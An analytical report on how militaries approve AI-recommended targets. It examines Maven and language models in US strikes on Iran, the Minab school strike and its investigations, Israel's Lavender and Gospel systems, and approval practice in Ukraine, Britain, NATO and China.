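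Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, thinks 90 days is too short. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from software that recommends targets. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the previous update, is less worried. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said that the current text can adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. That trust is easier to justify for weapons that might hit their own side. A wrong target list usually harms strangers far away, and the military may never find out about the mistake. Horowitz also said that Congress could usefully write the human role into law.

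### What the approver sees

Maven shows users a digital map with labelled detections, and they can select one to compare the weapons available to strike it. According to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, the system also turns its data into a prioritised list of targets for the commander. Users can also query the data. The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives the example of asking for every missile launcher near a hospital. This could help a careful planner avoid the hospital if the data includes it.

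Palantir has published a video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrates how a user approves targets. Missy Ryan, the journalist who chaired the Council on Foreign Relations panel, said it reminded her of clicking through workplace training. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted four clicks and compared the program to software for managing customers. These comparisons are slightly unfair, because in a real operation the clicks might only record a decision that people had reached after hours of work, and a demonstration can't show whether they did that work.

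Public accounts also leave unclear whether the screen shows details that would matter a great deal to an approver: how old the intelligence is, whether anyone has vetted it, and which sentences came from a language model. If the model's sentences are not marked, a commander could mistake a chatbot's summary for an analyst's, much as readers of the report on the Chinese ship apparently did.

Chatbots may also set the order in which people consider targets. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported an official's description of chatbots that rank targets for human review. ScatterAI's *Pentagon Confirms AI Chatbots Will Rank Kill Lists* (2026), a news summary, says the military was developing systems to produce prioritised target lists and recommend the order of strikes, with human operators retaining final approval, but does not name a programme. The headline's "confirms" is rather strong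 for an official's description of work in development, though the description fits other reports of how the military was already using Claude.

A ranking of targets is harder to check than a single target. An officer who reviews the first target on the list and finds it sound still doesn't know whether it belonged at the top. To find out, the officer would have to read about the lower-ranked targets too, which the ranking was meant to make unnecessary.

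### What officials say about human control

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave the best-known assurance of human approval in a post on X on 11 March 2026. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", he wrote. He added that they also decide what not to shoot and when (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). He said AI could turn work that used to take hours, and sometimes days, into seconds, but he did not say how long the final decisions take.

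Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that commanders distinguish between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. According to Amoussou, a defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

These assurances are probably true. No public evidence contradicts the claim that a person approved each American strike on Iran, and the system's designers clearly expect someone to. But the assurances would be true whether a commander spent an hour questioning an analyst or glanced at a list and clicked, so they don't show how carefully anyone reviewed the strikes.

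A Defense Department official also seems to have misstated the rules, telling NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive calls for appropriate human judgment, and Shanahan's account shows that it allows weapons to select targets themselves. The official may have been describing the military's practice, which it could change without amending the directive. The same official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but did not say which decisions are critical.

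When an audience member asked Shanahan whether a person would have checked each of the first day's 1,000 targets, he said that any targeting team would start from the position that someone "absolutely, positively, must". His view of normal practice deserves weight because he has 36 years of military experience, including responsibility for targeting units. But he has retired, and he described parts of his account of the Iran strikes as an assumption.

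### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to give people control over AI-enabled decisions. They said that AI now does more to identify and recommend targets, and leaves people less time to intervene (*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Army Times, 2026). The warning applies to AI that recommends targets as well as to weapons that attack on their own.

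This was very probably a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that does not write legislation. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university. None represented the Pentagon. Their testimony is therefore informed outside criticism and cannot establish how commanders approved targets in Iran.

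Feldstein, the witness from Carnegie, had made a similar argument at the Council on Foreign Relations. He suspected that people tend to accept information when they have no time to ask how old it is.

Shanahan's description of the commander's job complicates this argument. He said a three-star commander does not read every file from the beginning, but relies on a team of professionals to explain why a target is on the list, in what may be "very brief conversations". A commander can reasonably approve a site in a minute if the team has studied it for weeks, but an extra ten minutes might not help much if the team has copied an old entry from a database. The value of approval therefore depends heavily on the people who handle the file before it reaches the commander.

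### Who is left to object?

Planning an assault typically involves around 40 specialists, according to the Wall Street Journal's reporting in The Decoder. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such a group has built-in checks and balances because its members know different things. AI may consider the same factors, he said, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reached a decision. In 1999, the officer who doubted the target in Belgrade had not helped prepare it and happened to remember an old report. A cell of 20 people would be less likely to include someone like that than a staff of 2,000. Shanahan thinks Central Command probably had too few targeting experts in any case.

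The Pentagon has also cut the staff who worked to prevent harm to civilians. In 2022, it adopted a plan to create a centre for civilian protection and place specialists in its commands who could advise planners on where civilians were likely to be and help investigate reports of civilian deaths. The Brennan Center wrote in March 2026 that the Pentagon had shut down most of its civilian-protection efforts. The Pentagon had also halved the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees much of the testing that Directive 3000.09 requires.

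The commander has lost civilian-harm specialists, advisers who did not approve strikes but had a reason to look for a school or clinic missing from the target file. With fewer investigators, the military is also less likely to discover which approvals were mistakes, which makes it harder to correct the software or database behind them.

Months after cutting the test office, the Pentagon said in a memo of 9 March 2026, reported by Bloomberg (2026), that making Maven a formal, permanently funded programme would allow rigorous testing standards and create clear lines of accountability. It planned to complete the change by the end of September. The memo's wording suggests that those standards were not fully in place when the war began, nine days before the memo.

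Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer now at Georgetown University, told the Wall Street Journal that the safeguards against leaving decisions to AI were "underinvested in now". Her view carries some weight because she generally favours military AI, and her report with Mikolic-Torreira argues that commanders could use it for much more than targeting. Several military officials told the Journal they also worried that people rely on AI too much, a habit known inside the military as "The computer said to do this."

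AI could give reviewers more time if the military chose to use it that way. Shanahan suggested it could search for evidence against a target and provide second and third checks before approval. He would like targeting officers and analysts to have "a little bit more time" for review, and said he used to make that case often. He is less sure of it now because the pressure to strike more targets has become so intense.

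## What went wrong in the strike on the school at Minab?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The strike killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to a count attributed to a UN fact-finding mission. The building was once part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base, and the American target database still listed it as a military site about ten years after it was separated from the base. Most of what is publicly known about how that happened comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon had still not published its investigation in late October.

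### A correct note in the wrong place

Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues traced the building's history through satellite images in the New York Times article *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up separating the building from the base. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls became blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) adds that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The children were legally civilians whoever their parents were.

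The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the database of possible targets. Every location in it has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. For the school, that agency was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, a person familiar with the process told the Washington Post. The central system, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Stale entries were not unusual, and some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

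These details come from a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. The Defense Intelligence Agency gave its reply to Bloomberg, so the report appears to be a republished Bloomberg story and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of Bloomberg's later reporting.

According to the same report, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Analysts looked at the building several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database entry. An American official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school about seven years before the strike, but that staffs and agencies didn't share the information widely enough for it to reach the people who develop targets.

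The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says the military used seven-year-old satellite images, but images from 2019 would have shown the fence and the separate entrances. Perhaps nobody studied them closely, or perhaps the label came from much older images and nobody checked it against the 2019 ones. "Seven years" may also have originally referred to the analyst's note. If the images were from 2019, newer ones might not have helped unless someone had looked at them and asked what the building was.

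Sources also disagree about what the military thought the building was. The Los Angeles Times reported that its old classification was a naval facility. One person told the Washington Post that the building was on file as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. An Iranian news agency has described a large complex there with a clinic, a car repair shop and a workshop for furniture and household appliances, so the factory label may have had some basis. The building was not on file as a school in any of these accounts.

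### From the database to the strike list

The school was on the target list before the war began. Senator Kaine, a Democrat, refers to "preselected lists of targets" in a letter to Hegseth (Kaine, 2026). Staff added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack, and it is unclear whether the school was one of them. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site hadn't already been on a target list, because the United States had spent decades planning for a war with Iran.

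During the planning, Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to the Washington Post. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. This could mean that Maven picked out the building from new intelligence, or that it moved an existing database entry onto a list. The second is much more likely, because the data the Defense Intelligence Agency passed to Central Command already labelled the school building a military target. Barnes and colleagues report that officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from that data. The officers may well have done so in Maven.

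Software also warned that the intelligence was old, but CNN reported on 7 July, citing three sources, that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings. The platform staff use to develop targets includes alerts telling them to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams quotes CNN as saying the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Commanders put the targets on the strike list anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", because they didn't want to hold up the target lists at the start of the war.

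These accounts don't give the number of targets that carried a warning. If most targets did, the alerts would have been little help in deciding what to check first, though staff could still have started with buildings in towns. It is also unclear whether the alerts appeared in Maven, where the recommendations were.

It is also not known whether Central Command carried out formal vetting, which commanders are reportedly allowed to skip, though it did review its targets before the war. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign, but the official was describing what should happen. CNN's later report makes it more plausible that commanders skipped it.

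Two other checks might have saved the school. Former officials told Albergotti that reviewers who notice something odd about a site normally ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone had asked for one at Minab. The check is limited because it starts only after a person becomes suspicious. The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and mosques. Wes Bryant, who worked at its civilian-protection centre, told the Associated Press that officials knew the list was out of date and that Hegseth's staff cuts had stopped updates to it.

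Nobody has said publicly who approved the target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believes a person made the final decision. He had no part in the operation, but his opinion is informed and agrees with the military's stated practice.

### The morning of the strike

The war began on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. After bombs started falling on Tehran at around 9:40, the school's staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools were closing. The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45, but other accounts place it later. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths, reports that an injured teacher remembered the first missile hitting the school steps at around 11:16 and a second hitting the building less than a minute later. Airwars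 counts at least two missiles, while Iran's education ministry said there were three.

The attack also hit other parts of the compound, and the Associated Press counted at least five damaged buildings in satellite images. A verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base beside the school, and only the United States was using Tomahawks in this war.

The missile that hit the school probably went where its planners sent it. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the UN mission rejected the possibility that the school was hit by accident during an attack on the base. American data labeled the building as military, so better missile guidance would not have prevented the strike.

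Counts of the dead vary. EconoTimes and Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, both report that UN investigators counted 157 dead, and Shalev reports that 123 of them were children. Airwars reached the same two figures by identifying victims by name, and thinks the total could be as high as 168. Yeung (2026), in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, covering the UN report for CNN, gives at least 156 dead, including 120 children. Those numbers match the toll an Iranian prosecutor announced in April, which included a six-month-old fetus. Iranian officials and state media had earlier given totals of 168 and at least 175, which are less well documented than the lower figures.

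### What the investigations have found

By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The military then opened a formal investigation that would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to the people who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

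It did not appear, and on 13 July, 25 Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) asked to receive the full text within a week. They wrote that, if the reported toll was right, the strike was the largest civilian-casualty incident involving the American military since 1991.

The military had also left out a routine step. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, explains that a damage assessment has three stages. The military finished the first two, which establish whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target, within a week. In the third, analysts review all the relevant intelligence to work out what happened, but as of early July nobody had ordered it. An American official told CNN that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay came from the need to examine mistakes going back years. Central Command had also given only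 a handful of officers access to the interviews. The need to examine old mistakes may explain why the report was late, but it is a poor reason to keep early lessons from commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran.

In September, Bloomberg published findings from officials involved in the unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, summarises the findings as four causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and "an overreliance on artificial intelligence". The headline overstates the findings, because AI is only one of the four.

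It is unconfirmed whether anyone assessed the likely civilian harm at this building before the strike. An assessment would have helped only if the staff doing it had questioned the building's label as a military site.

The UN mission published its own report on 17 September. It covers the strikes on the school and on a sports centre in Lamerd, which together killed at least 178 civilians, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). On the school, the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard of proof is lower than the one for a criminal conviction. Shalev writes that the investigators contacted Washington three times and got no reply, so they reached their conclusion without the American account.

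Anzalone says the mission concluded that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school building. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators considered American forces reckless. Together, these findings suggest that the forces meant to hit the building but hadn't done enough to find out what it was, not that anyone knew it was full of children.

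President Trump has at different times blamed Iran, said "I don't think it was us", and accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. The Pentagon's report was still unpublished on 23 October, eleven days before the midterm elections. None of the accounts cited here mentions a later release, but nearly all predate the elections, so the report may have been published since.

### Bad data, fast software or rushed review?

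The strike would almost certainly not have happened if the database had listed the building as a school. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. The error could persist only among people who relied on the database and didn't check other sources. An analyst worked out in 2019 that the building was a school, and according to Albergotti, Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Reviewers in the Belgrade embassy case had less chance of finding their mistake, because every database they checked was wrong.

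Software's role is harder to judge. In March, officials told Barnes and colleagues that they thought the error was a common human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. By September, investigators were reportedly listing overreliance on AI among the causes. Both accounts can be right, because people applied the wrong label and overreliance on AI may explain why nobody removed it.

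Maven could have made the old label look more convincing. An entry that nobody has updated for ten years looks neglected in a database, but it looks like current intelligence when it appears on a newly ranked list with precise coordinates. Maven's speed also left less time for each target on the first day, because commanders with slower tools would have chosen fewer targets. But the Guard's navy was a high priority, so the base at Minab, with the school still listed as part of it, might have been on a shorter list too.

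No public evidence shows that a language model's hallucination caused the strike. The wrong label is years older than the language models in Maven, so a hallucination isn't needed to explain the error. Barnes and colleagues write that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if the school was one of them, the model would most likely have been repeating the military's mistake. A language model might also have made the mistake harder to notice by summarising the file without the age of the intelligence, but nobody has reported that this happened.

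The best-supported explanation is that the error got through because people skipped or rushed the review. According to CNN's sources, commanders had a warning about this exact problem and went ahead. Their own side had also largely caused the shortage of time, since planning had gone on for weeks and the United States had a say in when the war began. Shanahan said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder.

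CNN's account warrants caution because its sources are anonymous and blaming the commanders would suit the intelligence agencies, just as blaming an old database would suit the commanders. Central Command did not answer The New Arab's questions about the account. Still, three sources agreed that commanders bypassed the warnings, and the American official who defended the investigation to CNN acknowledged "multiple layers of potential missteps". On the present evidence, the old label made the strike possible, and the decision to go ahead without checking it matters more than anything Maven did. A slower staff using the same database could have made the same mistake if it had been as unwilling to wait.

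### Could better-connected software have caught the error?

A link between the 2019 tool and the target database would have shown the analyst's note to the people who needed it. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. At Minab, that check could have revealed the play area. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can process far more information than the people who build target lists. He thinks a simple internet search might have been enough.

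A language model seems well suited to this work because it could read Persian business listings for thousands of sites, which no targeting staff has time to do. Its mistakes would also matter less than when it proposes targets. If it wrongly reports a school, an analyst loses some time. If it misses one, the military is no worse off than without the model, provided nobody takes the lack of a warning as proof that the site is safe to strike.

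That is plausible but unproven. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence for earlier promises that Maven would reduce civilian harm. Many of the models Vals AI tested marked this same school as a target, so a model given only the image might not have helped. The benefit would have to come from the other records, but those can also be wrong, and an enemy who knew about the check could label a barracks as a school on a public map. A person would therefore still have to resolve each mismatch.

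The bypassed warnings are a more serious problem for this proposal. Commanders had already received software warnings that the intelligence was old, and a second alert might have been bypassed too. A stricter system could keep a target off the strike list until a named person had looked at recent evidence and recorded what it showed. That would have delayed some of the first day's strikes, and CNN's sources said the warnings were bypassed to avoid delay.

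## How do Israel, Ukraine and NATO members arrange approval?

Israeli intelligence officers who approved targets in Gaza have told reporters how long they took and what they checked. They described the first weeks after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, and the Israeli military (the IDF) rejects much of what they said. No one has given a comparable account of the American strikes on Iran. Ukraine, Britain and NATO have published principles and described their software, but they have said much less about how people review individual targets.

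### What Lavender and Gospel did

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, is based on the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. They said the Lavender program used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

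The program learned which characteristics known militants shared, then searched for them in everyone else. Abraham's examples, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months, come from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. The book describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. Officers chose a threshold score, and anyone above it became a potential target.

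Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings as possible targets. The IDF (2024) says the system combines data from many sources and suggests objects that an analyst should check for links to an armed group. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that Gospel generated targets "almost automatically". Both sides accept that Gospel proposed locations, but they disagree about how closely anyone examined the proposals.

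Neither program is known to be a language model. Scoring people by their similarity to known examples is an older technique, and it produces a number instead of text. Such a program can give an innocent person a high score, though it doesn't write false reports as a chatbot can. Like anyone reviewing a language model's nominations, the officers who used it had a long list and very little time.

### Where the figures come from

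The best-known figure is 37,000, the number of Palestinians Lavender marked as suspected militants. Four of the six officers gave Abraham roughly that number. One of them, a senior officer called B., said it was the peak and that the total changed with the threshold for marking someone. Officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and at times a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence workers. The figure is the number of people marked, not the number Israel attacked or killed. The IDF denied that such a kill list existed.

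The 10 percent error rate came from a manual check. According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that the program was right about 90 percent of them. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists automatically. The 90 percent is the share of marked people who were marked correctly. If it applied to all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly.

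The 90 percent accuracy figure may well not have applied to everyone Lavender marked. With a sample of 300, the true share could be anywhere from about 86 to 93 percent by chance alone, and lowering the threshold would probably reduce it further. It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham writes that the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas", but later says the other 10 percent were not in its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a clerk could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified.

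Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds per review. He said he spent about that long on each target and reviewed dozens a day, checking only that the person was a man, since the military wings have no women in their ranks. He could usually tell from the voice. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Other sources confirmed that checking the person's sex was the only check required on the identity of a suspected junior militant. But B. also said that the likely harm to civilians was assessed afterwards, so the 20-second review was only part of the approval.

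B. said that errors usually happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. This check could catch very few of those errors, because the new user's voice would also be male. But the short review saved a great deal of work, since checking 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. One officer defended the policy on these grounds, saying that only senior commanders were worth an intelligence officer's time.

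The officers also described fixed limits on civilian deaths. One said the army allowed up to 20 for each suspected junior militant, and another said up to 15. B. said the limit started at 15, fell to five and later rose again. The army accepted more than 100 for several senior commanders. Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander in the American-led campaign against Islamic State, said the limit in that campaign was typically zero for a low-level commander, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

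These limits were maximums, so they don't show how many people died in a typical strike. They made approval faster because an officer could compare an estimate with the limit instead of deciding whether killing this particular man justified killing his family. The estimate could be wrong. Abraham reports that automated software miscounted the civilians in each house, and that several times the target wasn't at home when the bomb fell.

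Fairly junior people made some of the decisions that led to a strike. A separate program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's house. One source said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord".

### The Israeli military's account

The IDF describes a procedure with three decisions, made by different people. A trained analyst identifies the target, and an authorised intelligence officer approves that identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal, humanitarian and operational advice. Before each attack, staff must take feasible precautions and weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm. They may not make that judgement for a whole category of targets at once.

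On this account, Lavender is a "general-purpose database" that organises and connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups. An analyst may not treat someone as a target merely because his name is in it. Similarly, an analyst has to examine the basis of each Gospel suggestion, and an intelligence officer has to approve the result. The IDF says both tools reduce mistakes by helping analysts find the latest relevant information.

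The IDF went further in an earlier statement, published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), saying that it doesn't use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It also said that analysts must carry out independent examinations, and it denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

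The IDF's fuller account, last updated in October 2026, still gives no review times, rejection rates or error rates. The IDF could dispute the 20-second and 10 percent figures much more convincingly by publishing its own.

### Can both accounts be true?

The IDF's account and the officers' account are partly compatible, because most of the IDF's account describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they did in a few chaotic weeks. An army can have a strict rule that its staff ignore. Even the IDF's claim that Lavender was never the sole basis for a target might be literally true if an officer had also listened to a voice and someone else had estimated the number of civilians in the house. In both accounts, a person approves the strike.

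But if the army told officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence, it did not require an independent examination of those targets, whatever its standing procedure was. Applying a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths without weighing each case also contradicts the claim that commanders assessed every strike individually.

The IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant is the weakest part of its account. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the military had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads, and that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He stressed that people make the decisions. He did not name Lavender, according to Abraham's account of the lecture, so it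 is possible that Lavender is only a database, but the lecture is still very hard to reconcile with the IDF's broader denial.

There is less evidence about the review itself. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that Israel used these tools more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the systems. The officers' account is believable partly because it reflects badly on them and because several of them agree on the main points.

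They disagree about the dates. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war and stopped mainly to save bombs. The others said automatic use of Lavender's lists began about two weeks in, and one said the list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later. If E. is right, automatic approval may have covered far fewer strikes than readers might infer from the 37,000 figure.

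### Evidence since 2024

More officers have since spoken to the directors of the documentary *NAZA*, whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The directors interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, write that one officer knew of hundreds of cases in which he cleared a strike while families were at home going about ordinary life. The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims* reports that officers described a system that used data from thousands of hacked phones, in which the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone could be enough to trigger an attack.

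This adds detail to the 2024 account but is only partly independent of it. Abraham conducted both investigations, and he and Szor had already published some of the film's testimony in earlier articles. All the soldiers are anonymous.

In *NAZA's allegation of a system*, an opinion article for an Israeli news site, Grobman (2026) objects that the film mistakes one part of the targeting process for the whole. He argues that intelligence and casualty estimates were only inputs to a commander's decision. This is a fair point about the limits of what intelligence officers could see, since a commander might have rejected some of their targets without telling them why.

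A commander can question a file only if it shows where its contents came from. Ynetnews quotes former senior officials who said that reports to Israeli commanders often didn't make clear whether a piece of information came from a person or from AI. One doubted that even the person who prepared the report knew.

Other critics say better review of individual targets would not be enough. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which would limit even an honest reviewer. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with Kurz (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that concludes Lavender violates international humanitarian law. That conclusion is easier to defend if the officers' account of the review is accurate than if the IDF's is.

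Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that when officers approve thousands of targets in seconds, we can tell very little about who is being killed from the fact that a human signed off. He retells a newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, where the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported 1,500 targets struck. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000, or roughly 430 a day, faster than the American average in Iran.

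Ben Daniel's article is openly partisan, and the totals don't separate the effect of AI from that of looser rules. But if the account of the meeting is accurate, approved targets were scarce and political leaders were pressing the army for more.

In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. Three security sources confirmed that the project existed, and one put the training data at 100 billion words. An officer who presented himself as the project's leader had already discussed it at a conference. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and +972 could not establish whether anyone had started using it. The model was mainly meant to answer questions about particular people, such as whether two of them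 had ever met.

Nothing in that investigation connects the large model to air strikes. The unit's smaller language models were already in use in the occupied West Bank, where, according to the sources, they helped commanders choose people to arrest. These models transcribe and translate calls, and one searches for words that suggest "troublemaking". Commanders who don't know Arabic can read the results without going through the unit's language specialists, who might notice a mistranslation like those in the Israeli targeting files. The military replied only that professionals use such tools in a rigorous process.

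Less is known about approval in Israel's newer systems. Kikar HaShabbat's *המסמכים נחשפים* ("The Documents Revealed"), from June 2026, described internal documents about AI that analyses intelligence from drones over Gaza and Lebanon and builds a continuous "target bank". The military said the technology does not replace human judgement. In Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, an Israeli colonel praises systems that give everyone from headquarters to the pilot "the same system with the same data". That must make coordination much easier, but it also means the pilot and the analyst rely on the same record.

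### Ukraine

Ukraine's main battle-management program, Delta, puts reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared map. Computer vision marks possible vehicles and equipment in drone video, and Ukraine's defence ministry has said that one such tool, Avengers, finds about 12,000 items of enemy equipment a week. Officials say that usually an analyst or drone operator confirms what the object is, and the commander of a unit with a suitable weapon decides whether to attack it. Ukraine has not published how long people take to review the software's detections or how often they reject them.

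A Ukrainian drone operator often watches the target on live video until shortly before impact, unlike an Israeli officer working from phone records. The video makes it easier to recognise a tank, but not necessarily to tell whether the person beside it has surrendered. Ukraine also has a reason to examine strikes afterwards, because drone units earn points for their hits and can exchange them for equipment. Units submit video of each hit, and staff verify it before awarding the points. This produces an unusually good record of successful attacks, but units have little incentive to submit footage of their mistakes.

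Some drones fly the last few hundred metres or more by themselves because Russian jamming cuts the radio link. The operator chooses a target on the screen, the software locks on to its shape, and the drone follows it. A person has approved that target, but the operator can't call off the attack if a civilian walks into view after the link fails, or if the software switches to a similar vehicle nearby. The guidance software uses computer vision and doesn't need a language model.

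### Britain, NATO and China

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from Britain's Ministry of Defence, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean a person supervising the weapon in real time, or only setting limits in advance on how it operates. The standard is therefore about as flexible as the American one, and both are written more for weapons than for software that recommends targets. A 2024 directive on dependable AI covers military uses more generally and makes named senior officers responsible for them.

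Britain's Ministry of Defence announced in 2025 that it would spend more than £1 billion, partly on a Digital Targeting Web due in 2027. The web is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces, so that a ship or satellite could find a target and an aircraft, drone or cyber unit could attack it. In British operations, ministers generally set the limits and military commanders approve individual strikes with legal advice. The ministry did not say in its announcement how long a commander would have to check a target sent through the web, or whether the commander's screen would label text written by a language model.

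NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in March 2025 for the headquarters that runs the alliance's operations. The announcement listed targeting among the system's uses and language models among its tools, so NATO is more open about this than most of its members. The alliance's 2021 AI principles call for clear human responsibility but don't set out a procedure for reviewing a target.

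Approval is more divided in NATO than in a national force. The member governments agree on the kinds of target that forces may attack, and the operational commander approves targets within those limits. A country can still refuse to let its own aircraft carry out a strike, a power known as holding a "red card". The officer who holds it has a separate chain of command and a reason to question the strike. That officer could catch errors that a single staff would miss, provided they have separate national intelligence.

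China has published very little about approval. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it called autonomous weapons unacceptable if they kill with no human control at any stage and cannot be stopped once started. A program that ranks targets for an officer would fall well outside that description. No reliable public account shows who in the Chinese military approves a target that software has proposed, or what that person must check.

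| Force | Who approves | What they must check | Reported review time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
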